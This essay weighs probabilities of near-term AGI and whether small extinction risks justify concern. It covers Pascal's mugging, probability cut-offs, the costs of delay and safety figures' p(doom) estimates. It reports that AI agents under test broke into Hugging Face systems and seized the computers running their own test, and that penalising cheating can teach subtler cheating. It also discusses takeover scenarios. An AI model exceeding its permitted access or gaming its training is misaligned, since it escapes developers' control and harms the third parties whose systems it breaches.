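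The same thing happens with AGI. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that makes AGI by 2035 practically impossible, and is 99% sure that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, he would put the probability at 5%. His overall figure is then at least

0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 2,000

which is five times too high. To get below 1 in 10,000 he would have to be more than 99.8% sure of his argument, and the future of a technology is not a subject on which people have earned that kind of confidence.

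The calculation from past failures leads to the same conclusion. For nine more years of research to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance per year, as judged in 1956, must have been below about 1 in 90,000. Somebody who believed that in 1956 would have been 99.9% sure that a hundred years of AI research would fail. There was no basis for such certainty, because human brains already do what the machine would have to do.

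A sceptic might start instead from the more reasonable 1 in 300, which gives 2.4% for those nine years, and claim that what we have learned since lowers the figure. To lower it below 1 in 10,000, the evidence would have to favour "no AGI by 2035" by more than 240 to 1. Naam's data are far weaker evidence than that. They show AI systems doing some real research jobs and improving at them, though more slowly than enthusiasts believed. A credence below 1 in 10,000 is therefore unreasonable, although someone could reach a number that small for a much more specific event, such as a named company building AGI by a particular method in a given month.

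### Which probabilities remain

Someone who starts at 2.6% for AGI by 2036 would fall below 1% only by treating the progress of the past few years as evidence against near-term AGI. That is hard to justify. If AGI were ten years away, people would expect AI to pass harder tests every year and start helping with AI research. Such progress would be less likely if AGI were fifty years away.

Most of the reasonable disagreement is about how much more likely the current evidence would be if AGI were coming by 2036 than if it were not, which is a matter of judgement. Someone who thinks AI could easily have become this good at tests and programming without being near AGI might say only twice as likely, which raises the two starting figures from 2.6% and 12.3% to 5% and 22%. Someone who finds it very surprising that AI already speeds up its own development might say ten times as likely, which raises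 them to 21% and 58%. Probabilities from about 5% to about 60% for AGI in the next ten years are therefore all defensible. The median expert's estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey falls within that range, as do the estimates of many people in the AI safety community.

Higher probabilities need stronger evidence than anyone has published. Being 95% sure of AGI by 2036 takes evidence favoring it by about 135 to 1 if one starts from Laplace's rule, and 700 to 1 from the lower prior. Nearer dates need stronger evidence for the same probability. For AGI within one year, the two starting probabilities are 1.4% and 0.3%, and raising them to 50% takes evidence of 71 to 1 and 369 to 1. METR's public report isn't evidence that strong, because a different analysis of the same scores gives an acceleration of 1.1. People who have seen more evidence may have better grounds for high probabilities,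 and the AI Futures Project's forecasters reach theirs by trusting a detailed model of how research speeds up. Everyone else can take 2027 seriously as a possible date without believing it is likely.

More evidence should come soon. Anthropic has promised an analysis of how fast it is progressing. OpenAI's figures on real research jobs would be even more useful if it kept publishing them, because the two sides predict different results. If AI is about to take over AI research, the sixteen-minute figure should rise to hours during 2027.

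## Whether a small probability is enough to justify concern

The usual reply to critics who call concern about AGI a religion is that even a small chance of disaster justifies the concern, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, the low end of what the evidence allows, can make this argument. If it works, someone who thinks the chance is much lower can make it too.

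### The argument and its premises

The moral philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell wrote a deliberately minimal version of the argument for colleagues who dismiss the danger. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later. Nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away, and reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five.
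2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people could lose control of their own affairs by degrees.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, and a 1% chance of building such a technology within a decade is one.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautions, though he leaves open in a footnote what the precautions should be. He usually cannot tell whether philosophers who dismiss the danger think the risk is negligible or think it is right to ignore a non-negligible risk. Both positions seem unreasonable to him.

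The 1% in this argument is the chance that superintelligence will be built, not the chance that it will kill everyone. If superintelligence, once built, had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be 0.1%.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that with so much at stake, people need very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to fear. Nobody yet knows how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend, and he finds that people who tell him to relax usually offer intuitions instead of a method for doing this. He also points out that laws and treaties take years or even decades to establish, so a government that waits until it knows when AGI is coming may act too late.

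Doctors reason in much the same way about chest pain. They test many patients who are not having a heart attack, because missing one is far worse than running an unnecessary test. But they know roughly how often chest pain turns out to be a heart attack, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

### Whether uncertainty guarantees one percent

Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes the mistake of concluding that AI will be fine because we don't know how it will go. But our uncertainty also doesn't guarantee a 1% chance of disaster.

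In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) calls this kind of move the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone who lacks good evidence for an implausible claim gives it a modest probability, then multiplies that by enormous stakes. Thorstad imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. We can imagine countless such futures, but at most one can happen, so most must have tiny probabilities.

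Thorstad is mainly criticizing a more ambitious argument than the one about AI. Some philosophers think preventing extinction now is overwhelmingly important because vast numbers of people could live later. For that to be true, the risk of extinction must be high today, fall at least ten-thousandfold within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million years. In the comments under Thorstad's post, Chappell replied that he was only explaining how expected value works, and that the carols were not remotely as credible as a future that becomes safer. The basic argument for AI safety requires much less than this because it can rest on the lives of people who already exist, but it still requires evidence for its 1% figure.

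In the thread under Chappell's post, an AI researcher who writes as fergusq put the chance of superintelligence in any single decade at far less than 1%. He argued that recent progress did not raise that chance, because language models cannot work out what they are unable to do and then efficiently learn it. He quoted Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against "exaggerated ideas" of what Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could do. Computing seemed to be advancing very fast in her day too, but the first general-purpose electronic computer was a century away.

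Chappell answered that Lovelace should have thought rapid progress more likely to continue in her own decade than in an arbitrary one, but could still have been 99% sure that it would soon hit an obstacle. He imagined a list, made at the end of history, of the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. He thought nobody could credibly deny that the present belongs on it. If superintelligence were equally likely to follow each of the hundred periods, the chance that it follows this one would be 1%. The argument is rough because superintelligence might need something unlike any of those periods, or might never come.

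David Mathers, who works on forecasting, made a different calculation, starting from a 25% chance that AGI arrives in the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% per decade. He divided this by five to allow for the sceptics' views, which left 0.5% for the next ten years, and he still thought that worth worrying about. He was unsure of the 25%, and he agreed with fergusq that AGI will probably not arrive within a decade. He objected to fergusq's certainty, because a person can find other people's arguments bad and still allow for having misjudged them.

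Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, thought this kind of humility would justify taking almost any claim seriously. Clever people have spent years studying flying saucers. Hinduism has 1.2 billion followers, including far more professors than believe in near-term AGI, and its claims matter enormously if true. Bouchard asked whether everyone should therefore give Hindu cosmology more than a 1% chance of being true. Mathers replied that AGI, unlike a supernatural claim, would break no known law of physics, and that some of the world's most innovative companies are trying to build it.

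Bouchard is right that the number of believers is poor evidence by itself. fergusq added that AI companies would have to say AGI was close whether or not they believed it, because some could go bankrupt if investors lost faith. But the case for a probability of at least 1% can rest on the measured progress of AI systems rather than on the number of believers or the companies' claims. Even someone who ignored that progress could reasonably put the probability of AGI within ten years at 2%.

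Bouchard also complained that a 2% forecast is unfalsifiable, since ten years without AGI would not show that it was wrong. The same is true when an engineer gives a dam a 2% chance of failing, but people can judge her estimate by her reasons and her record on many dams. No forecaster has a record on many AGIs, so people have to use forecasters' predictions about intermediate steps in place of that record.

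### The year of 10%

If a small chance of AGI matters, the median year for its arrival may be the wrong date to publish. Some campaigners for a pause want forecasters to give most prominence to the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. They borrow an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined aliens emailing humanity to say they would land in fifty years. The campaigners argue that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of a landing this year, governments would not plan around the year in which a landing became more likely than not.

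The change would have moved the headline date of Eli Lifland's August 2026 forecast for an Automated Coder from January 2030 to June 2027.

Flood planners already act on small probabilities. Dutch engineers have built sea defences for storms they expect less than once in a thousand years. They can base their estimates on long records of water levels, whereas the estimated chance of AGI arriving soon depends much more on the forecaster's judgement and on what counts as AGI. fergusq pointed out that the Metaculus questions the campaigners relied on consist of specific tasks, which a company could train one system to pass without making it generally intelligent or dangerous.

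If forecasters headlined the year by which they see a 10% chance of AGI, that year would also pass without AGI nine times out of ten, even if their forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Newspapers that mistook *AI 2027*'s modal year for a prediction would probably do the same with a 10% year, and each one that passed would look like another failed prophecy. Forecasters could easily publish both the 10% year and the median. Governments could use the 10% year to judge how soon they might need a plan, and everyone else could see from the median that the forecaster does not expect AGI that early.

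### Twenty million expected deaths

Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of killing everyone. The world has about 8 billion people, so

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

0.0025 × 8 billion = 20 million expected deaths

Over ten years, that is an expected 2 million deaths a year, more than die on the world's roads. But road deaths happen every year, whereas in this example there is a 99.75% chance that AGI kills nobody and a 0.25% chance that it kills everyone. A government that spent money on reducing the risk from AGI would most likely never know whether it had helped.

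The result changes greatly with the inputs.

| Chance of AGI in ten years | 5% risk if it arrives | 1% risk if it arrives | 0.01% risk if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 million | 4 million | 40,000 |
| 1% | 4 million | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.01% | 40,000 | 8,000 | 80 |

If both probabilities are 1%, the expected death toll over a decade is 800,000, which still warrants concern. If both are 0.01%, it is 80, and almost any other cause of death deserves more attention. So whether the high stakes justify concern depends on the probabilities.

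The conditional risk is the harder of the two to support. Bengio cites Katja Grace's 2023 survey, in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The question had no ten-year limit, and respondents were not asked to assume that AGI had arrived. The 5% in the example is therefore only a placeholder, though it is low compared with the figures many safety researchers give.

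Vasco Grilo, who commented on Chappell's post, put the risk of human extinction from all causes over the next ten years at one in ten million, which gives 800 expected deaths. He supported some research and precautions but did not think more were urgently needed. If AGI has even a 5% chance of arriving in that time, his estimate implies that the chance of it then killing everyone before the decade ends is below 1 in 500,000. He said he knew of no quantitative empirical model that supported a higher risk. But no such model supports 1 in 500,000 either, and someone who is unsure how a new kind of machine would behave has little basis for a number that small.

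### What the numbers would justify

The argument most easily supports research, monitoring and cheap precautions. A programme that cut the 0.25% risk by one hundredth of its size would save 200,000 lives in expectation. Charities that prevent malaria save a life for roughly $5,000, so at that price the programme would be worth up to $1 billion. If the chance of AGI were 0.01% instead of 5%, the same programme would save 400 lives in expectation and be worth up to $2 million, so the lower probability would justify much less spending, but still some.

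fergusq had a reply that would hold even if he accepted the 1%. Effective altruists usually ask whether other people are neglecting a problem and whether more work would solve it, as well as how important it is. He thought AI safety failed both of the extra tests. Companies, universities and governments already take AI risk seriously, and nobody can study a technology that does not exist.

The second point goes too far. In 1942 physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe used calculations to persuade his colleagues that it would not, three years before there was a bomb to test. He could rely on well-established physics, and AI researchers have no comparable theory. Even so, METR's investigators learned something about automated research at Anthropic before AI could do the research alone. His point about neglect is stronger. If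 thousands of people already work on a problem, the next person will usually add less than the first did.

Donors who give up other causes for AI safety need to compare it with those causes. Thorstad quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Among the 8 billion people now alive, that would save 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each, which is more than malaria prevention costs per life. Greaves and MacAskill meant their figure as a lower bound, and a chance of 1 in 20,000 would make AI safety half as expensive per life as malaria prevention. They also count future people, whom this calculation leaves out. A donor who wants to move money from malaria prevention to AI safety has to defend either the higher chance of success or counting future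 people, and a 1% chance of AGI doesn't support either assumption.

Mathers thought society should spend something on the risk of AGI within ten years, but he gave his own money to animal welfare and did not know how much effective altruists should give to AI safety.

A worldwide halt to AI development needs still more justification. Its advocates have to show that a halt would lower the risk rather than move the work to whichever country or company ignored it, that governments could enforce it, and that it would prevent more harm than it caused. This would be easier to show if the risk were high. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so even a 5% chance that somebody builds it within ten years would mean about 400 million expected deaths. His case for a halt depends on superintelligence being that deadly, which arguments from modest probabilities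 do not establish.

### Pascal's wager and the mugger

An argument that multiplies a small probability by a huge loss reminds many people of Pascal's wager, and the resemblance suits critics who already think of AI safety as a religion. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should try to believe in God even if they think it unlikely that he exists. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness. If he doesn't, they lose only some worldly pleasures. With a probability *p* that God exists and a finite cost *c* of believing, the expected value of belief is

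*p* × ∞ − *c* = ∞

The answer is infinite for any *p* above zero, so the evidence for God's existence no longer matters.

The best-known reply to Pascal's wager is the many-gods objection. Some other god might send Christians to hell, or might reward only people who never believed anything without proof. If the probability of such a god is above zero, belief also has an infinitely bad possible outcome. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so the wager no longer gives anyone a reason to believe or not to believe.

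Pascal's mugging is a related puzzle that doesn't involve infinities. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, it first appeared in a blog post by Yudkowsky, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim pays him. Critics cast Yudkowsky as AI safety's prophet, but he also wrote this famous warning against this kind of reasoning. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the idea into a dialogue in which the victim is Pascal.

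Bostrom's mugger has no weapon. He offers to repay Pascal's wallet with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, which he says he can provide by magic. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is one in ten quadrillion. He values every happy day equally and the wallet at one day, so the offer is worth

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days

and he has to hand over his wallet. If he had been more doubtful, the mugger could simply have promised more.

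Chappell is inclined to treat the size of the promise in such offers as a reason to doubt it. If a promise of *N* happy days never has more than a 1 in *N* chance of being true, its expected value never exceeds one day, however large *N* is. He finds the high stakes in preventing human extinction much more credible than the mugger's.

The basic argument differs from the mugging mainly because nobody can raise its stakes at will. It can be made by counting only 8 billion people. Evidence can also change the probability. If AI systems stopped improving for five years, the chance of AGI would fall and so would the expected deaths. Nothing the mugger's victim learned would help him, since the mugger could always raise the stakes enough to outweigh his doubts. Bengio makes the same reply when he says that probabilities of 5% "are not Pascal's wager territory", and that the losses need not be infinite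 to be unacceptable.

People also don't treat a 1% risk as too small to matter in other areas. A 1% chance is more likely than tossing seven heads in a row. If 1% of airline flights crashed, there would be roughly a thousand crashes every day, and most people would think it reasonable to stay at home. The 0.25% risk in the worked example is smaller, but still far larger than one in ten quadrillion.

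### How small a probability people may ignore

Philosophers disagree about whether any probability is low enough to treat as zero. Bradley Monton defends such a cut-off in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Maximising expected value usually works well for someone who makes the same kind of bet many times, because wins eventually make up for losses. But a person who gives up everything for a one in a quadrillion chance of paradise will almost certainly end up with nothing, and with only one life, they can't repeat the bet until they win.

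The proposed cut-offs vary widely. Thorstad reports that the Marquis de Condorcet suggested ignoring probabilities of around 10⁻⁵, the mathematician Émile Borel 10⁻⁶ and Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, about the chance of tossing 51 heads in a row. The 0.25% risk is 250 times Condorcet's cut-off, the highest of the three, and 5 trillion times Monton's.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) makes the case against any cut-off below which a probability is too small to matter. "Fanaticism" here is a technical term for the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is always better than a modest benefit for certain. Wilkinson doesn't find this view appealing at first sight, but he argues that rejecting it creates worse problems.

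One of his arguments starts with the certainty of saving one life. A 99% chance of saving ten seems better, and a 98% chance of saving a hundred seems better still. Each trade multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten, and after about 3,500 trades the chance has fallen below Monton's cut-off. Somebody who refuses to give up the certainty of saving one life for the last gamble must either refuse one of the trades, even though it makes the prize ten times larger for a tiny loss of probability, or prefer each option to the one before without preferring the last to the first.

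Another way to avoid this conclusion is to say that extra lives count for less once the universe already contains enough good things. But then whether to take a long shot today could depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, which seems irrelevant.

Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how someone divides it up. Greaves and MacAskill note that cycling 35 miles carries about a 1 in 1 million chance of death. A cyclist who ignored risks of that size would never wear a helmet on a 35-mile ride. If she rode that far each week for forty years, her chance of being killed would be about 1 in 500, which she should not ignore. A defender of cut-offs can sensibly tell her to consider the risk of all her rides combined, but this requires a way of deciding which risks to combine.

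The basic argument does not depend on settling this dispute. Wilkinson's view implies that small probabilities of extinction matter, and Monton's implies the same unless they are trillions of times smaller than 1%. The dispute becomes important only for a figure such as Grilo's 10⁻⁷, which Condorcet and Borel would have ignored but Monton would not.

### One person's share of the work

The problem returns when a person asks what her own work will achieve. Suppose everyone in AI safety together could reduce the 0.25% risk by a tenth. That would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 4,000 and save 2 million expected lives. If 10,000 people share the credit equally, each lowers the probability by 1 in 40 million and saves 200 expected lives.

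A chance of 1 in 40 million is far below Borel's cut-off. Under his rule, each of the 10,000 should stay at home if considered individually, but all of them should go to work if considered as a group. Donations raise the same problem. If Greaves and MacAskill's estimate scales in proportion to the amount given, a $1,000 donation has a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the chance falls to Monton's cut-off only when the donation is as small as five cents.

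An EA Forum post likens voting to work on causes with a small chance of success, and few people call voting a Pascal's mugging. Statisticians estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Voting can still be worthwhile because the result affects hundreds of millions of people and the votes add up. By that standard, a career in AI safety isn't irrational just because one person is unlikely to make the difference.

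But unlike a voter, who knows which candidate her vote helps, a safety researcher may not know whether her work makes people safer. Members of the community disagree about whether joining Anthropic does. Good work can also backfire in subtler ways. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. A company that learns how to make its AI a little more reliable might decide to release it sooner.

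If a researcher's career has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 40 million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, her expected contribution is 20 lives saved, compared with 200 if her work were certain to lower the risk. If the chances were even, her expected contribution would be zero, however high the stakes. She therefore needs to know something specific about what her project does, which she can't learn from the basic argument.

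One way to answer such doubts is to assume that more people could live in the future. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Thorstad quotes, takes an estimate that 10⁵² happy people could live in the future, gives it a 0.01% chance of being right, and concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by even 1 in 10²⁰ would create an expected 10²⁸ extra lives. Stakes this large could justify almost any project, because no plausible doubt about whether it works could outweigh them.

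In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a mugging based on this reasoning. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger needs no magic for his argument, because everyday actions have some minute chance of affecting the future of humanity, which might be immense. But buying the pint might also harm that future, and nobody could say whether benefit or harm was more likely.

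Thorstad thinks people who argue this way underestimate how quickly doubtful premises shrink their large numbers. Giving one premise a 1% chance divides the expected value by a hundred, and doing so for three independent premises divides it by a million. An estimate based on 8 billion lives becomes negligible after several such divisions. One based on 10⁵² lives stays large after many more, but by then the probability may have fallen below even Monton's cut-off. The charge of Pascalian reasoning is fair against someone who defends a project in this way, but not against someone who only wants governments to prepare for a 0.25% chance that everyone dies.

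### People who die during a delay

The many-gods objection is a reason to look for a second possibility with stakes as large as the first that favors the opposite choice. For AI, the obvious one is that superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill people. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could prevent those deaths, each year of delay would mean up to 60 million more deaths, three times the expected deaths in the worked example.

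In 2003, Nick Bostrom counted all the people who could ever live and argued that reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who already exist and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because everyone now alive will otherwise die of something.

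The simplest version of the calculation shows why. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would live another 1,400 if superintelligence abolished ageing and disease. If the chance of catastrophe is *r*, building it raises average life expectancy whenever

(1 − *r*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *r* below about 97%. The sum compares only building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Bostrom's fuller models also allow for safety improving over time, and for many assumptions they recommend moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before its full release.

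The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concedes to more cautious readers that it sets aside the perspective of minimising existential risk, and that anyone deciding what is best overall would have to consider it. A critic in the LessWrong discussion said the paper assumed away "almost all moral and practical problems" and expected people to quote it in support of going faster anyway. The reply was that the view was worth studying as one part of a more complex morality. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and thinks AI may kill him before he turns 65, calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

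A decision to delay depends on what a year would buy. Suppose AGI is ready and carries a 5% risk of killing everyone. Waiting a year to make it safer saves expected lives if

(reduction in risk) × 8 billion > (chance that AGI would prevent most deaths) × 60 million

If AGI were certain to prevent most deaths, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, from 5% to below 4.25%, to save lives on balance. If AGI had only a 20% chance of doing so, a reduction of 0.15 points would be enough. If nobody did any safety research during that year, the risk might not fall at all, in which case the delay would only lead to more deaths.

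The harm from delaying AI is therefore serious enough to weigh against the risk of extinction, but it doesn't cancel the argument for concern the way a rival god cancels Pascal's wager. People who invoke the two gods have no evidence for comparing them, and their infinite rewards can't be weighed against each other. Here both losses are finite, and researchers can learn more about the chance of catastrophe and how fast AI is likely to improve medicine. People can also end a delay when it stops being useful, but they can't reverse an extinction. Bengio would accept finding a cure for cancer a bit later in exchange for controlling the risks.

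Bostrom's comparison with surgery is limited because a patient decides for herself whether to accept the risk. A company that released a dangerous superintelligence would impose the risk on 8 billion people, most of whom had never agreed to it. Young, healthy people would have the most years to lose, while people who are dying might reasonably want superintelligence sooner.

The objection is strongest against a long halt. It is much weaker against monitoring AI companies, testing their systems or planning for an emergency, because these need not delay a cure by much. Even someone willing to accept the risks of AGI for the sake of a cure would have reason to want these precautions.

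## Whether the community's confidence and conduct fit its probabilities

Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving soon has good reason to support monitoring and cheap precautions. Many of the best-known people in AI safety believe something much stronger. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) quotes a speaker in a documentary trailer who knows people working on AI risk "who don't expect their children to make it to high school". Those parents must think disaster is more likely than not, and an argument about 1% risks doesn't support their view.

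### Who has said what

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence built with anything like current methods. The title gives no date, but in *The Problem*, a position statement from the month before, the institute said it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

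In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave different figures for different events. Some are from a public lecture series, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), and others are from an interview that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

Others are less alarmed. Liron Shapira asks guests on his podcast, Doom Debates, for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to catastrophe from AI. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract, thinks research on controlling AI is going better than expected. He still put his p(doom) at 25%, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Stephen Casper, who has worked with Britain's AI Security Institute, is "relatively unworried" about extinction, according to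 Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*.

| Who | Event | Period or condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence by current methods | Near certainty |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years of September 2026 | More than 10% |
| Buck Shlegeris | AI misalignment ends ordinary life, through death, enslavement, war or bioweapons | Within a year of November 2026 | "Maybe 20%" |
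| Christiano | Superintelligence exists | Within a year, if nobody slows down | About one in three |
| Christiano | AI takes over | Within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takes over | Within three years | "High", with no figure |
| Christiano | AI takes over | If developers take the fastest and easiest path | About 50% |
| Turner | "Doom" | None stated | 25% |
| Casper | Rogue superintelligence kills everyone | None stated | Low, with no figure |
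| Vasco Grilo | Humanity dies out from any cause | Within ten years | 1 in 10 million |

Christiano's takeover is a different event from Hubinger's extinction. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge, and that a person who tried to stop them would have as little effect as one who tried to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover in his sense could leave everyone alive.

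His figures are at least consistent with one another. If superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within a year, and a rushed superintelligence has an even chance of taking over, the risk for the year is

1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 17%

In the interview he said that the risk would be "significantly more" than 10% if developers went full speed ahead. In 2023 he had also put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one. His forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have changed much more. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that extremely powerful AI had a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

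### Claims that need an argument of their own

The argument from small probabilities can be made with a 0.1% risk of extinction, and Hubinger's figure is more than a hundred times as large. A critic who asks why he believes his figure may already agree that a much smaller risk would matter.

Philosophers call it a motte-and-bailey when someone defends a bold claim by retreating to a modest one. Critics of AI safety can do the reverse by showing that AGI is unlikely to arrive in 2027 and concluding that nobody needs to prepare for it.

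Shlegeris's 20% chance of disaster within a year needs especially strong evidence. The record of past AI research suggests a chance of between 0.27% and 1.4% that AGI arrives within the next year. Even if AGI were certain to bring disaster, reaching 20% would take evidence that favours AGI within the year by about 18 to 1 starting from the higher figure, or 92 to 1 from the lower. His estimate is easier to justify if it includes disasters caused by AI that falls well short of AGI, which might still start a war or help release a bioweapon. But he would then have to show what such systems could do and why they would do it.

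Christiano offers evidence of this kind. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained control of the computers running their own test. He says the agents went through nearly the same stages as an attempted takeover would, except that they did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. He argues that developers train AI systems to get high scores, and that penalising a system for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly.

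The incident shows that AI agents can do serious damage nobody intended. Whether a more capable group of agents would go on to overpower a government is a separate question, and Mowshowitz thinks it is the main point on which many people disagree with Christiano. He believes it could happen, but he also lists ways it might not. For instance, the AI might get its high score and stop there, or people might notice while they could still undo the damage. Zack Korman, a security expert who used to worry about extinction, expects people to notice in time. In Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he says that bad things can happen short of extinction and that people then get a chance to stop them.

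Near certainty is the hardest position to support. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them, so the systems do things "nobody asked for and nobody wanted". This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would want what its makers intended. To get from there to almost certain death, one also has to believe that what it wanted would be incompatible with human survival, that nobody would discover and fix the problem in a weaker system first, and that the superintelligence would win. If each of those three steps has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the total is

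0.9³ ≈ 73%

To reach 95%, each step needs a chance of more than 98%.

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that developers have to succeed every time. If every new superintelligence carried a 10% risk, the total risk from thirty of them would be 96%. But the risk would stay at 10% each time only if people learned nothing from the earlier ones. AI might also stay at about human level for several years before going far beyond it, which would give researchers more warning and more help. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares need only show that this has more than a few per cent chance of happening and saving everyone.

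### A resignation and the calls for a pause

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 looked to some people like fanaticism and to others like publicity for the company, which was weeks from a stock-market listing. The publicity explanation fits the facts poorly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had worked there for four months and that employees must stay six before they own any of their shares, so he left with none. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly.

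Giving up money is good evidence that someone means what they say. The evidence is slightly weaker here, because a person who expects disaster by 2030 has less use for shares they would sell in 2031. Giving up money also doesn't show that the person is right, since someone who sells their house because they believe a prophecy of a flood is also sincere.

Much of what Coxon said was measured. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, and that he sometimes found its fear of OpenAI and China excessive. Hubinger, who publicly supported him, added that the risk from present models is low and that he was worried about superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times'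 *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* Other statements were much less careful. Coxon wrote that no other human activity poses this level of danger, which is a large claim given the thousands of nuclear warheads that exist.

Fortune (2026) notes that several researchers had already left AI companies with similar warnings, and that two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said. Members of a sect do not usually confirm a defector's claims in public.

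Many people in AI safety also want AI development to slow down or pause. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. By July, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to regulate the technology and slow it down, according to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Signing letters and lobbying for treaties is ordinary politics, and it does not require believing that extinction is likely. Casper, for example, supports a pause because he fears that a few companies will hold enormous power and leave the public enfeebled.

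For people who support a pause because they fear extinction, the estimated risk matters a great deal. If AGI would otherwise have prevented most deaths, delaying it by a year saves lives only if the delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Suppose the risk of a takeover is 10% and half of all takeovers would kill everyone, so the risk of extinction is 5%. A one-year pause then has to remove about a seventh of that risk, which is a plausible aim. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.25% cannot justify the same pause, even if it would remove the risk entirely, unless she argues that AGI is unlikely to save so many lives.

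So people who want a halt to prevent extinction usually need the high probabilities and have to defend them. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interviewer of the AI researcher David Krueger similarly writes that anyone who wants to give the state great new powers must persuade people that an apocalypse is plausible "rather than merely imaginable".

### The attack on Altman's home and the Zizians

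In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, hurting nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to kill everyone inside. By May he faced 13 felony charges, including attempted murder. Religion News Service reports that he called himself an "AI safetyist" in a podcast interview in January and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Abrams describes a manifesto that named AI executives to kill.

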